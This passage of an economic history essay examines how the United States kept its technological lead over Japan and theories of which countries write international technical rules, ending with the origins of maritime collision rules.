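Henry Ford's engineers already knew from older American industries how to make parts that fitted together without filing. In 1913 they added a moving assembly line, and the time needed to put together a chassis fell from about twelve and a half hours to about one and a half. A Model T cost more than 800 dollars in 1908 and less than 300 by the mid-1920s. American cars were large and used a lot of petrol, which suited American buyers. But mass production combined with new technology also enabled them to dominate the world trade in motor vehicles in the 1920s, as the economic historian Gavin Wright (2007) points out in *Historical Foundations of American Technology*.

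Much of the American advantage carried over from the age of steel. Wright describes how nineteenth-century machine-tool makers kept losing their best people, who left to manage or found firms in other towns. One historian traced the careers of ten leading machinists. On average each had passed through five or six firms and about four manufacturing towns, taking his methods with him. In the leapfrogging model of Brezis, Krugman and Tsiddon, a leader is vulnerable only if its old experience is of little use with the new technology. American experience with metalworking machines was very useful for making cars.

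The United States also had the fuel, pumping nearly two-thirds of the world's crude oil in 1913. In *Origins of American Industrial Success*, Wright studied trade from 1879 to 1940 and found that the most consistent feature of American manufactured exports was their heavy reliance on nonrenewable natural resources, such as minerals. That reliance grew over the half-century before the Great Depression.

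David and Wright (1997), in *Increasing Returns and the Genesis of American Resource Abundance*, argue that geology only partly explains the American advantage in resources. The United States exploited its deposits far more fully than other countries did, across almost the whole range of industrial minerals. It had a national geological survey from 1879, and by about 1900 more than twenty American schools granted degrees in mining. BBVA OpenMind's *Technological Change and the Evolution of the U.S. National Innovation System* reports that many of the first schools in these fields had public funding. So the resource advantage was partly an advantage in training, as Ding's theory would suggest, although training could not have made up for a lack of oil in the ground.

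### Laboratories, schools and two world wars

Nelson and Wright (1992), in *The Rise and Fall of American Technological Leadership*, divide the American lead after 1945 into two parts. The older part, in mass production, rested on resources and the size of the home market. The newer part, in science-based industries, came from heavy spending on research and on educating scientists and engineers.

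The newer lead began before the Second World War. American companies founded research laboratories and hired many scientists in the 1920s, and continued to do so during the Depression. *How Industrial Research Labs Turned the U.S. Into a Tech Superpower* (2026), a summary of research on 1.6 million patents from 1856 to 2000, dates the country's technological rise to this change in organisation. Patents measure invention rather than productivity, so this is consistent with the evidence that American productivity passed Britain's in the 1890s. The United States had led in productivity for a generation before it had a comparable lead in research, and Wright stresses that it was not the world's scientific leader when it first became the richest large economy.

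In a 1999 paper Wright argued that American firms could organise research in laboratories after 1900 largely because a national network of people already shared technical knowledge. In the following decades New Jersey Standard, an oil company, worked closely with MIT and developed processes such as fluid catalytic cracking, which breaks heavy oil into petrol.

Skills changed more sharply, and the United States did not keep its lead with its old skills alone. American machines in the nineteenth century let unskilled workers replace craftsmen, while the electric motors and continuous processes of the twentieth were associated with employing more high-school graduates. The economists Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz documented this change and link it to the new technologies. The influence may also have run the other way, with firms developing methods that suited the better-educated workers schools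 were producing.

The world wars made the lead look larger than it was. America's share of world manufacturing, which had reached 44.7 per cent in 1953, was back to about 31.5 per cent by 1980, almost exactly where it had been in 1913. Income per head shows a similar pattern for some countries but not for others. These figures come from the historical estimates that Brezis and colleagues reprinted:

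| American income per head compared with | 1950 | 1979 |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 53% higher | 52% higher |
| Netherlands | 81% higher | 38% higher |
| Japan | 449% higher | 37% higher |

Japan and the Netherlands, which war had devastated, closed much of the gap with the United States once they recovered. Britain did not, although its industry had survived in better shape. The American lead over Britain in income per head was about 13 per cent before 1914 and far larger in 1950. Some of that increase must reflect Britain's losses in two wars, but a gap caused only by war should have narrowed in three decades of peace.

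The National Academies' *Science, Technology, and Innovation in the United States* traces three lasting features of the American innovation system to the Second World War: large federal spending on research, a focus on defence, and small new firms that bring inventions to market. By the mid-1950s American research universities were the best in the world and attracted students from everywhere. The National Academies' *Mastering a New Role* (1993) attributes the country's unchallenged position in those years partly to its unique but temporary economic and geopolitical situation after the war.

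However, research was not the main source of growth in these years. Productivity rose by nearly 3 per cent a year, and studies of individual industries suggest the fastest gains were in transport, energy and trade. Firms moved goods in containers and by lorry, and governments built highways and pipelines. Wright suggests seeing much of this as one long adaptation to the car. That supports Ding's view that the gains come from spreading a technology widely. The economic historian Alexander Field thinks this source of growth was already weakening before the oil crisis of 1973.

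### Japan closes the gap

American firms lost their lead in memory chips about fifteen years after creating the market. A dynamic random-access memory chip, or DRAM, holds the data a computer is working on. Intel sold the first successful one in 1970. Between 1976 and 1980 Japan's trade and industry ministry helped fund a joint research programme in which five rival electronics companies developed ways of making denser chips. The companies then built large plants and worked hard to reduce defects. In 1980 a Hewlett-Packard manager reported that chips from the company's worst Japanese supplier failed less often than chips from its best American one.

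Intel stopped making DRAMs in 1985. In 1986 Texas Instruments and Micron were the only large American firms still selling them to other companies, and Japanese firms had about three-quarters of the world market. Japanese firms also passed American firms in total chip sales that year. They had already overtaken American firms in consumer electronics. The American company Ampex sold the first practical videotape recorder in 1956, but Japanese firms made nearly all home recorders.

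Americans took this as a sign of general decline. *The Challenge to U.S. Leadership in High-Technology Industries*, one of the more careful assessments, judged that American science was still ahead in most areas but that Japan had clearly gained ground in producing and trading high-technology goods. The American Prospect (1992) wrote that the country's technological leadership had "dwindled precipitously" and blamed twelve years of opposition to public investment. Wright lists the complaints of other critics, who thought that American companies clung to mass production, neglected quality and training, and put lawyers and financiers in charge of engineers. Brezis, Krugman and Tsiddon suggested that Japan might be overtaking the United States, based on income figures that stopped in 1979.

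The forecast was reasonable given the numbers. *The 1990s in Japan* (Hayashi and Prescott, 2000) puts Japanese output per head at 58 per cent of the American level in 1970 and 86 per cent in 1991. If the ratio had kept rising at the same rate, Japan would have caught up in 1999. Instead, the ratio had fallen to 74 per cent by then.

Japan's total factor productivity grew by 2.4 per cent a year from 1983 to 1991 but by only 0.2 per cent a year in the rest of the 1990s, according to the figures Ding uses. The conference paper gives a smaller drop, from 2.0 to 0.3 per cent, for slightly different years. American total factor productivity grew at close to 2 per cent a year in the 1990s, well above its average of 1.2 per cent for the century.

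Japan's economy as a whole had been further behind than the alarm implied. The economist Caroline Betts ranks Japan 16th among twenty rich countries in output per person of working age in 1990, and 17th in 2018. Its factories were among the best in the world, but its shops, farms and offices were not. Japan in 1990 resembled Germany in 1913, which was also ahead in the most visible industries but behind overall.

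### Why Japan stopped catching up

Growth in output per head changed in both the United States and Japan in the 1990s, but far more in Japan. Between 1970 and 1991 it was about 2 per cent a year in the United States and nearly 4 per cent in Japan. In the 1990s the rates were 2.6 and 0.6 per cent. Japan's slowdown accounts for roughly five-sixths of the change in relative growth, and faster American growth for the rest. Explanations based only on American strengths can therefore cover only a small part of that change, unless they also explain why Japan slowed.

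The obvious suspect is Japan's financial crisis. Share prices peaked at the end of 1989 and had lost more than half their value by 1992. Land prices followed, and many loans went bad. If banks could no longer lend, Japanese firms might have had to give up good investments. In the published version of their paper, Hayashi and Prescott (2002), in *The 1990s in Japan*, found no evidence of this. Their earlier version gives the details:

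- Firms had built up large financial assets in the boom, and they sold these to pay for investment when bank lending fell.
- In 1998, the worst year for lending, the profits that firms retained were more than enough to pay for a normal level of investment.
- Small firms, which depended on banks for outside finance, still held liquid assets worth about 40 per cent of their capital.
- The link between bank lending and employment across Japanese prefectures and cities was much weaker than the link that other economists had found across American states in the recession of 1990–91.

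They concluded that low productivity growth caused the slump, but they did not explain why productivity growth slowed. Part of the slowdown may be a measurement error. Their figures don't adjust for idle factories, and a plant running at half capacity looks inefficient even if its technology is excellent. Banks may also have hurt productivity, since many kept lending to weak firms to avoid admitting losses. That would tie up workers and capital that better firms could have used. However, data on large Japanese manufacturers show that productivity also fell within individual firms during the 1990s, so bad lending can't be the whole cause. It probably made the slowdown worse, but the evidence that it started the slowdown is weak.

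Software best explains why Japan lost ground in information technology itself. Ashish Arora, Lee Branstetter and Matej Drev used patents to compare listed American and Japanese technology firms from 1983 to 2004. Innovation across the industry increasingly depended on software, Japanese firms used less of it in their inventions, and American firms pulled ahead most in the products that needed the most software. The three economists also found some evidence that Japanese firms were short of software engineers, whose skills differ from those needed to make chips with few defects.

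Universities are one reason for the shortage. American universities began to open separate computer science departments in 1962, each on its own initiative, while Japan's national universities needed the education ministry's approval for a new department. The decentralisation that Drezner favours may have helped here. The National Academies reported that American universities were also awarding more than half of their engineering doctorates to foreign-born students, many of whom stayed. The geographer AnnaLee Saxenian found that Chinese and Indian engineers ran about a quarter of the technology companies founded in Silicon Valley between 1980 and 1998. Japan had few foreign engineers, and its universities taught mostly in Japanese.

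Using computers mattered at least as much as making them. Much of the American productivity boom of the late 1990s took place in wholesale and retail trade and in finance, where firms reorganised their stock control and paperwork around computers. Japanese retailing was harder to reorganise because a 1974 law gave local shopkeepers a say over whether a large store could open nearby. Chains that could not open large stores had little use for computer systems that managed hundreds of them. The government loosened the law only in the early 1990s, partly under American pressure.

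Defence spending and antitrust policy had their main effects earlier. American military and space programmes bought every integrated circuit that American firms sold in 1962, which paid for the learning that made chips cheap enough for civilian buyers. But by the 1980s, when American firms were losing to Japan, the military was a minor customer. The effects of antitrust policy lasted longer. A 1956 settlement required AT&T, the telephone monopoly, to license its existing patents, including those on the transistor. In 1969 IBM, facing another antitrust case, began to sell software separately from its computers, which opened a market to independent software firms. Some of this openness also helped Japan, whose companies built their early electronics industry on American licences.

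### The 1986 semiconductor agreement

The United States also put pressure on Japan directly. American chip makers complained that Japanese firms were dumping chips, or selling them abroad below cost, and that the Japanese market was closed to foreign firms. In 1986 the two governments signed an agreement under which Japan's trade ministry would monitor export prices to prevent dumping in the United States and other countries. A confidential letter recorded an expectation that foreign firms would raise their share of the Japanese chip market from about 10 per cent to more than 20 per cent within five years.

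President Reagan decided in 1987 that Japan was not complying and imposed tariffs of 100 per cent on about $300 million worth of Japanese goods, including computers and televisions. The foreign share passed 20 per cent at the end of 1992.

The evidence on memory chips suggests that the agreement did not save the American chip industry. Higher export prices gave Japanese producers large profits and raised costs for American computer makers. The higher prices also made the market attractive to South Korean firms, and by the early 1990s Samsung was the largest DRAM producer. Most American firms that had left the business did not return. Intel recovered by selling microprocessors, in which Japanese firms had never been strong. The agreement may have helped American firms sell in Japan, and it probably helped the remaining American memory makers survive.

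It cannot explain Japan's lost decade. In 1990 Japanese companies sold about 25 billion dollars' worth of chips, roughly half the world market. That was less than 1 per cent of Japan's national income, even before subtracting what the firms spent on materials. The rise of the yen is a more plausible external cause. The yen roughly doubled against the dollar between 1985 and 1988, after the main industrial countries agreed to push the dollar down. This made Japanese exports more expensive, and the Bank of Japan responded with low interest rates, which helped to inflate the bubble that burst in 1990. But other countries, including Germany, have had rising currencies without losing a decade of productivity growth.

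### What the theories would have forecast in 1985

In 1985 the personal computer was new and Japan's memory chip makers were winning the market, so that year is a fair test of theories that scholars usually apply with hindsight. The table gives the forecast each theory would most naturally have produced.

| Theory | Natural forecast in 1985 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbents usually lead again (Perez) | United States, with a probability of about 0.6 | Right, without much confidence |
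| Leading economies have pairs of waves (Modelski and Thompson) | A new leader, because the American pair ended in 1973 | Wrong |
| Stable countries collect interest groups (Olson) | Japan, whose old groups broke up after 1945 | Wrong |
| The leader dominates the leading sectors | Japan, from its record in chips, cars and electronics | Wrong |
| High wages let a follower leapfrog | Unclear, since only some of the conditions held | Half right |
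| The leader spreads the technology most widely (Ding) | United States, if anyone had counted software engineers | Right, but Ding framed it afterwards |

The figure of 0.6 comes from the same formula as before. Leaders had kept their place in two of the three transitions before 1971, so the estimate is (2 + 1)/(3 + 2). Perez's rule gives the right answer on this basis, but it would also have been compatible with Japan taking the lead.

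The paired-wave scheme does worst because it made the clearest forecast. On its own list, the lead had passed to another country at six of the eight earlier transitions between pairs, counting the Northern and Southern Song as one country. Thompson later accommodated the continued American lead by tentatively treating information technology as the start of a second American pair.

The leading sectors of the period may have been microprocessors and software, which the United States dominated, as those who look for leading sectors can argue. But in 1985 many of them were looking at memory chips. In a 2024 interview with the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, Ding remarked that this school tends to judge the contest by exports. Japan looked strongest on that measure.

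Only some of the leapfrogging model's conditions held for Japan and the United States. Japan had the lower wages that the model requires, since an hour of factory labour there cost about half as much as in the United States in 1985. But American firms had invented the microprocessor and were not slow to adopt it, and their experience with earlier computers was useful. The model therefore gave reason to doubt that Japan could leapfrog the United States in computing. By the time the published version appeared in 1993, the rise of the yen had also pushed Japanese factory wages above American ones.

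The model fits the car industry better. Toyota and its rivals had developed lean production, in which workers keep small stocks and stop the line to correct defects. American firms with decades of experience in mass production at first saw little advantage in lean production, and Japanese firms took much of their market.

Olson's theory gets the winner wrong, but the shopkeepers' law is a good example of the interest-group influence he described. By 1985 Japan had been stable for four decades, long enough to form new interest groups. The theory doesn't specify how long that takes, so it could have been made to fit either outcome.

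Ding's explanation fits the evidence on software and services best, but it is weaker on timing. He told ITIF that general-purpose technologies take about four decades to raise productivity substantially. Four decades after the first commercial computers, which appeared around 1951, is the early 1990s, close to the American boom, but four decades after the microprocessor of 1971 is about 2011, when American productivity growth was slow again. The theory also does not fully explain Japan's slowdown, which began within a couple of years of the financial crash and was too abrupt to come from a gradual shortage of engineers.

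### Where the chips are made

The United States kept its lead in information technology in invention, use and overall productivity, but its share of chip manufacturing fell. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip makers, estimates that the country had 37 per cent of the world's chip-making capacity in 1990 and 12 per cent in 2020. By the industry's estimates, Taiwan had 92 per cent of the capacity for the most advanced logic chips in 2019, and South Korea had the rest.

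American firms helped the United States keep its lead. A 2013 piece in Japan Spotlight argued that the information technology revolution was, broadly, an American response to Japan's skill in manufacturing. Intel and Microsoft controlled the processor and operating system used in nearly every personal computer, and let suppliers around the world compete to make everything else. American companies no longer had to beat the Japanese at manufacturing if Taiwanese suppliers would do the work cheaply and well.

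Taiwan moved into microelectronics and personal computers in the 1970s, and by the early 1990s it was one of the largest exporters of personal computers, according to the Association for Asian Studies' *Asia's Role in the Four Industrial Revolutions*. In 1987 Morris Chang, who had studied at MIT and Stanford and spent 25 years at Texas Instruments, founded the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) with government backing. TSMC made only chips that other firms had designed, so American companies such as Nvidia and Qualcomm could design chips without owning a factory. The openness to foreign engineers that had strengthened Silicon Valley had also let the founder of Taiwan's most important company train and work in the United States.

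Japan lost more than the United States did from the same change. Its firms' share of world chip sales fell from about half in the late 1980s to about a tenth by the late 2010s. By a government estimate, Japanese companies made 70 per cent of an iPod in 2005 but only 20 per cent of an iPad in 2010. Manufacturing did move to Asia, as Americans had feared it might, but it ended up in a different part of Asia than they had expected.

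This is a loss of the lead if one counts factories, but not if one counts firms. American companies still have the largest share of world chip sales, because a chip that Nvidia designs and TSMC makes counts as Nvidia's sale. They also supply much of the equipment and design software that Asian factories use, which gives Washington the leverage for its export controls on chips.

Britain once held a similar position in textiles. In 1913 its machinery makers supplied 87 per cent of world trade in machines for preparing and spinning cotton. They sold American-style ring spindles to new mills all over the world, while most Lancashire mills kept their older machines. Wright thinks these exports, which had equipped Lancashire's competitors for decades, contributed to the collapse of the Lancashire cotton industry from the 1920s.

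## Explanations of who gets to write the rules

The simplest reason to expect the technological leader to write the rules for a new technology is that other countries need what it sells. Washington's leverage over Asian chip factories is an example. But countries without such leverage also write rules that others follow. Scholars explain this by the size of a country's market, the way its engineers and firms organise themselves, or the kind of harm the technology can do.

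### A game with two solutions

Suppose countries A and B make the same appliance to different technical standards. A common standard would be worth 5 to each, because firms could sell one product in both countries. A country that gives up its own standard has to spend 2 on changing its factories. Each cell of the table lists A's result first.

| | B keeps its own standard | B adopts A's standard |
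|---|---|---|
| **A keeps its own standard** | 0, 0 | 5, 3 |
| **A adopts B's standard** | 3, 5 | −2, −2 |

Both countries are better off with either common standard than with none, but each prefers its own. Once they settle on one, it is stable, because a country that switched alone would be worse off. Game theorists call this a mixed-motive coordination game, and the payoffs alone don't determine which standard will win. In *How the Battle of the Sexes sheds light on the battle*, Farrell (2024) recalls that the political scientist Jack Knight used such games to argue that power matters more to how social rules emerge than most economists think.

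Stephen Krasner, another political scientist, made a similar argument about states in *Global Communications and National Power* (1991). He found that in communications, states mostly disagreed about which of several mutually beneficial agreements to adopt, and their relative bargaining power decided the outcome. Most earlier research on international agreements had focused on how information and monitoring help states reach such agreements at all. There was little conflict when states did not mind which rule they got, as with the allocation of radio frequencies before the 1970s. Disputes usually began when a new technology changed the balance of power.

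Power can decide the result if the game changes slightly. If A's home market is so large that A would earn 4 even with separate standards, A would rather have no agreement than adopt B's standard and get 3. B still gets nothing from separate standards, so it adopts A's. A doesn't have to threaten B, because A needs the agreement less.

When power is very unequal, there may also be no common rules. In radio broadcasting and satellite observation of the earth, states disagreed about basic principles, and "stronger states have simply done what they pleased." A dominant leader may therefore have the power to set norms but not bother to use it.

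If Krasner is right, rules should move towards the preferences of whichever country has gained bargaining power. A declining country whose rules survived for decades against the wishes of stronger rivals would count against his view. The test works only if someone measures power before the dispute, because otherwise we could call any winner powerful.

### When the great powers disagree

In *All Politics Is Global* (2007), Daniel Drezner measures power by the size of a country's internal market. By that measure, the United States and the European Union (EU) were the great powers at the time. In an essay for Cato Unbound the same year, he argues that agreement among the great powers is both necessary and sufficient for effective global rules.

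The same game shows why two large markets can get stuck. If A and B would each earn 4 with separate standards, neither will adopt the other's and get 3. A country switches only if

value of a common standard − value of separate standards > cost of switching

Drezner argues that globalisation increases the benefits of common rules but barely changes the cost of switching to them. That cost is highest where people can't easily leave their line of work, because they turn to politics instead. Agreement should therefore be hardest over land, labour and consumer products. In Drezner's main example, genetically modified crops, neither the Americans nor the Europeans changed their rules, and the rest of the world split between the two sets.

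Smaller countries can block decisions in bodies where every state has a vote, but Drezner thinks this matters little because the great powers can take the issue to another body or hand it to private organisations, as they did with the technical management of the internet. Under this explanation, governments may still be in control when engineers or companies set the rules, and let them do so because they are content with the result.

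Drezner tested the theory on only four issues, which is little evidence for the claim that agreement between the great powers is both necessary and sufficient for effective worldwide rules. An effective worldwide rule that one great power rejected would show that agreement isn't necessary, and an agreement that the rest of the world ignored would show that it isn't sufficient. Ann Florini, replying in Cato Unbound, proposed climate change as a test, since the American government of the time was unwilling to bear the costs. China's market has grown enormously since 2007, and adding a third great power should make agreement rarer, because three governments now have to accept the cost of switching.

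### Large markets with strict regulators

A large market can also spread its rules without agreement between governments. In *The Brussels Effect*, the legal scholar Anu Bradford (2012) argues that EU rules reach the rest of the world this way. Companies that want to sell in Europe adjust their products, and many find it cheaper to sell the same product everywhere. They then have a reason to ask their own governments for similar rules, so that local competitors must pay for the same changes. In a later article, *Exporting standards*, Bradford (2015) argues that market forces alone can turn EU standards into global ones.

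Bradford sets five conditions for this. The market must be too large for companies to abandon. The government must have the capacity to enforce demanding rules, and it must want them to be strict. It must regulate something that can't easily move away, such as sales to consumers. A company can escape a rule on finance, by contrast, by booking the business elsewhere. Finally, making separate versions for different markets must not be worth the effort.

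The last condition is a matter of arithmetic. A company will make everything to the strict standard if

units sold elsewhere × extra cost per unit < cost of keeping a separate version

Suppose a car maker sells 800,000 cars a year, 100,000 of them in a market with strict rules, and would have to spend $80 million a year to keep a second version for its other markets. It will build every car to the strict standard if doing so adds less than about $114 to the cost of each car. If the strict market bought half of its cars, the limit would be $200. Software that checks a user's location may be cheap to split into versions, so companies could follow a costly rule only in the place that imposed it.

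David Vogel, a political scientist, had earlier named the California effect after the state, whose emission limits for cars were stricter than those in the rest of the United States. Californians accounted for about one in eight dollars of American consumer spending in 2020, according to an Arizona Public Radio (2022) interview with Vogel. German car makers took part in the European debate over emission rules in the 1970s, according to the same interview. On this account, strict rules need not drive business away, because exporters who already meet them gain when other places adopt them.

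The evidence is mixed, but it fits the mechanism. Richard Perkins and Eric Neumayer, in *Does the ‘California effect’ operate across borders?*, found that developing countries exporting cars and parts to countries with stricter emission standards tended to have stricter standards themselves. But Fredriksson and Millimet (2002), in *Is there a ‘California effect’ in US environmental policymaking?*, examined American states' spending on reducing all kinds of pollution between 1977 and 1994 and found at best a minor role for California. Carmakers have to meet the exhaust rules of the places where they sell, but not those places' rules on factory pollution. *Racing all over the place* reports that in industries that can easily move offshore, rules diverge instead of converging upwards or downwards, as Bradford's condition about things that can move away would suggest.

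In this explanation, the rule-writer doesn't need to lead in technology. It could import all its cars and still decide how other countries build them. The explanation fails where a large market sets a strict rule and separate versions are expensive, but companies still make a special version for that market or leave it.

### Countries that speak with one voice

Many technical standards come from private bodies in which governments play little part. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) together produce about 80 per cent of international product standards. Büthe and Mattli (2010) point out in *Standards for global markets* that international standards are nominally voluntary, but that members of the World Trade Organization must use them wherever possible as the basis for regulations that affect market access.

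The work passes through several stages, from a proposal to a final ballot in which each country has one vote. Committees settle the broad outline early and the details later, and normally don't reopen earlier decisions. An objection counts only if it comes with technical reasons. A firm therefore needs to hear about a proposal early, and its country needs to put forward a single position.

European countries usually have one national standards body, organised much like ISO, which passes information between the national and international levels. The United States has several hundred, including trade associations and professional societies. Many depend on selling their own standards, so they compete and share information only with their members. Büthe and Mattli call the fit between national and international bodies institutional complementarity. They think the European advantage is largely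 accidental, because these national systems developed long before international standards mattered much.

Their survey in 2001 and 2002 drew 1,385 responses from firms in the United States, Germany, Spain, Sweden and Britain. It covered chemicals, rubber and plastics, medical devices, petroleum products, and iron and steel.

| | American firms | European firms |
|---|---|---|
| Expect more standards to be international | 87% | 95% |
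| Think standards should be international first and foremost | 52% | 93% |
| Know of a new standard by the last stage at which they can change it | Under 70% | 83% |
| Often ask their national standards body for help | 3.1% | 16.0% |

A European firm was also 11.5 percentage points less likely than an otherwise identical American one to take part rarely or never. Firm size made no difference once Büthe and Mattli allowed for other factors.

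They use these results against the view that rules follow power. If that view were right, American and European firms should have been about equally satisfied with international standards, because the United States and Europe had similar economic and political resources. If ISO wrote down the practice of the largest market, American firms should have found its first drafts familiar, but they reported slightly more differences from their own practice than European firms did. Firms on both sides rarely asked their governments to step in.

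The survey records firms' opinions, however, and the voting rules offer another explanation. The EU then had fifteen members, each with a vote, while the United States had only one vote. That could explain some of the European firms' satisfaction, but not why they heard about proposals sooner.

A stronger test compares the same two economies in different fields. Büthe and Mattli's *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (The Regulatory Review, 2011) reports that European interests tend to prevail in private product standards and American interests in private financial ones. American institutions are well coordinated in finance and fragmented in products, and in Europe the pattern is reversed. A country's total power is the same in both fields, so it can't explain the difference. Power in a particular field still could, because American power may be greater in finance, where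 companies everywhere want access to American investors. To rule that out, researchers would need to find a country that reorganised its standards bodies and see whether it then prevailed more often without becoming more powerful.

### Engineers' committees

Büthe and Mattli see firms using technical language to pursue their interests. JoAnne Yates and Murphy, in *The unsung heroes of global technology?*, put more weight on the engineers. From the late nineteenth century, engineers built committees in which makers and users of a product worked towards a compromise. Firms adopted the resulting standards voluntarily because their own engineers had helped to write them.

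On this account, who organises the committees matters more than which country has the best technology. Charles le Maistre was secretary of the first national standards body, founded in Britain in 1901, and then of the IEC. He helped set up national bodies in several other countries, including the United States, at a time when Britain trailed America and Germany in using electricity. Olle Sturén, who pushed ISO to set far more standards from 1968, was Swedish.

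Yates worries that newer groups are giving up balance to gain speed. In Eastwood's *Engineering standards have long supported the world economy. But future challenges abound*, Yates points out that producers often dominate the industry consortia of the internet age, and that firms now send junior staff who have less authority to compromise. If Yates and Murphy are right, we should see firms adopt a standard less readily when its users did not help write it. If firms quickly adopt standards that a few producers wrote alone, that would suggest market power matters more than consent.

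This account works best for standards on parts that must fit together, because makers then have their own reasons to comply. Consent is harder to get for a safety standard, which often costs its adopter money and mainly protects someone else.

### Accidents that cross borders

Protection against shared dangers differs from the appliance game. Suppose two neighbouring countries run nuclear reactors. Better safety equipment costs a country 5 and prevents expected damage worth 4 at home and 3 next door. Neither country will buy the equipment alone, but if both do, each spends 5 and avoids damage worth 7. An agreement is worthwhile because some of the damage crosses the border.

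Such agreements are harder to keep. Once both countries have promised to buy the equipment, each gains 2 if it buys and 3 if it leaves the expense to the other, so the agreement needs inspections. Agreement is also harder to reach if only one country has reactors. That country would spend 5 to save 4, so it would refuse unless its neighbour offered a concession on something else worth between 1 and 3.

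The political scientist Florian Rabitz (2025) generalizes this last problem in *A theory of international technology regulation*. When a technology is new, a few countries have most of the capacity to use it and want to keep its benefits, while the others mainly see the risks. Nobody yet knows how large the benefits or risks will be. States therefore agree only on weak, voluntary rules. Binding rules become possible as the technology spreads and people learn more about it. By then, industries and institutions have grown up around the early guidelines, so the binding rules mostly repeat them.

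Rabitz's main example is nuclear power. States adopted two conventions within a year of the Chernobyl accident in 1986, but these covered warning and assistance after an accident, not prevention, and largely gave legal force to existing voluntary practice. Synthetic biology, the redesign of living things, could also do harm across borders, yet it is covered only by non-binding guidance. So the possibility of a cross-border accident doesn't seem to be enough to bring states to a binding agreement quickly, though an accident that has already happened may do more. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2025* (2025) notes that people have often resisted quality and safety standards until the harm to the public became politically damaging.

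Rabitz's theory is mainly about when states agree, but it also bears on who writes the rules. If later treaties repeat early guidelines, the people who drafted the guidelines have in effect written the treaties too. The drafters are likely to be experts from the few countries that had the technology first, and they have reason to keep the rules light. A strict treaty on a technology that only a few countries possessed would count against the theory. Rabitz's history of nuclear power contains a partial exception, since states signed binding conventions on liability for nuclear accidents in 1960 and 1963, when few of them had reactors.

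### Telling the explanations apart

A country with the best technology, the largest market, a strict regulator and a single standards body would write the rules under almost any of these explanations, so its success would do little to show which one is right. The useful cases are those in which different countries have these advantages.

| Explanation | Who should write the rules | What would count against it |
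|---|---|---|
| Bargaining power (Krasner) | The country that needs an agreement least | A weaker country repeatedly gets its preferred version |
| Great-power agreement (Drezner) | The largest markets, if they agree | An effective worldwide rule that one of them rejects |
| Strict market (Bradford, Vogel) | A large market that wants strict rules | Companies make a separate version for that market even though it costs more |
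| One voice (Büthe and Mattli) | Countries with well-coordinated standards bodies | Fragmented countries win just as often |
| Engineers' committees (Yates and Murphy) | Whoever brings makers and users together | Firms adopt producers' own standards just as readily |
| Cross-border risk (Rabitz) | Those who drafted the early voluntary guidelines | Strict, binding rules while few countries have the technology |

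Drezner and Bradford both start from market size, but they disagree about what happens when Europe and the United States want different rules. Drezner expects two rival standards, while Bradford expects companies to follow the stricter rules wherever maintaining separate versions is expensive. They disagree directly on data privacy, which Drezner listed in 2007 among the issues on which governments had converged little and Bradford counts among the EU's successes.

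Market size and organisation can matter at different stages. A large market with strict rules may push companies towards a common standard, while the committee that writes the standard's details may favour countries that arrive early with a single position. The two effects could be separated by finding international standards that differ from the largest market's practice and checking which countries' practice they resemble.

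The accounts also differ on the technological leader's role. For Krasner, a leader has bargaining power when others need its technology. For Bradford, and for Büthe and Mattli, technological leadership gives no advantage by itself. In Rabitz's account, the leader has a reason to oppose strict safety standards because it would bear most of the cost. A leader could therefore get its way at every stage and leave only weak rules, and someone counting treaties might mistake that for a lack of influence.

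## Who wrote the rules from steam to the internet

The country that leads in a technology sometimes writes the rules that others follow. In 1863, when Britain led in steamships and owned the largest merchant fleet, a British government order set rules for ships that meet at sea. More than thirty states had accepted them by the end of 1864, and today's rules descend from them. But in wireless telegraphy, car safety and data protection, most countries followed rules that the leader had opposed or declined to adopt.

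### Collision rules at sea

Sailing ships had a custom for avoiding one another that depended on the wind. It made little sense for steamers, which could travel in any direction. In 1831 a House of Commons committee looked into steamer accidents and suggested rules. Five years later government commissioners reported that nobody had adopted them and complained that "the evil continues to increase" (report reprinted in Irish Waterways History, *The rules of the road*, 2019).

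*The Colregs and the Princess Alice* (Kemp, 2007) describes local rules under which ships kept left in the Mersey and right in the Thames. In 1840 Trinity House, which ran England's lighthouses and pilots, told ships throughout the United Kingdom to keep right in rivers and narrow channels, and told any two ships that met in open water to turn right. Parliament made both instructions law in 1846. Turning right worked if both captains saw a danger, but if one expected to pass safely and the other turned, the turn could cause a collision.

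Britain and France replaced these rules in 1863 and kept the requirement to turn right only for ships meeting head-on. Steamships had to keep clear of sailing ships. At night a steamer showed a white light at the masthead, a green light on its right side and a red one on its left, while a sailing ship showed only the coloured lights. From these lights a lookout could tell what kind of ship was ahead and roughly which way it was heading.

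Britain applied the rules to every ship in British waters. Elsewhere it could bind only its own ships, so it invited other governments to accept the rules for theirs. If a government accepted, British courts would treat its ships as British in collision cases. Britain sent copies of the rules to other seafaring countries (U.S. Naval Institute, 1981). Besides Britain and France, 26 states accepted them in 1863, and the United States passed a nearly identical law in April 1864.

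A collision soon tested whether the rules applied on the open ocean. In April 1867 the British steamer *Scotia* hit and sank the *Berkshire*, an American sailing ship, in the middle of the Atlantic. The *Berkshire* carried no coloured lights, only a white one about four feet above the deck, and the *Scotia*'s officer took it for the masthead light of a distant steamer. The *Berkshire*'s owners argued that matching national laws could not change the law of the sea, and asked how many nations would have to join before they did.

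The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the owners in *The Scotia* (1871), and they recovered nothing. Justice William Strong agreed that "no single nation can change the law of the sea", but held that the rules had become law because nearly all the commercial nations had accepted them. After the ruling, a captain who ignored the rules risked losing his claim for damages as well as his ship.

Britain had the ships, the ports and France's agreement, so any explanation based on power fits this outcome, and we cannot tell from this case which advantage mattered. The drafters of 1863 left out the rule about keeping right in narrow channels. In 1876 a committee of British officials asked the government to restore it, but the government had not done so by September 1878, when the *Princess Alice* collided with a collier on the Thames and about 600 people died. The government restored the rule in 1880.

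The rules Britain drafted early also outlasted its power. American river pilots had used whistles since 1858 to agree on which side to pass. At a 1948 conference, an American delegate proposed using this system worldwide. The United States then had by far the largest merchant fleet, but the conference kept the existing signals, which announce a turn without asking the other ship to agree. Kemp thinks the American system might have saved the *Princess Alice* and finds its rejection hard to understand.

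### Boilers

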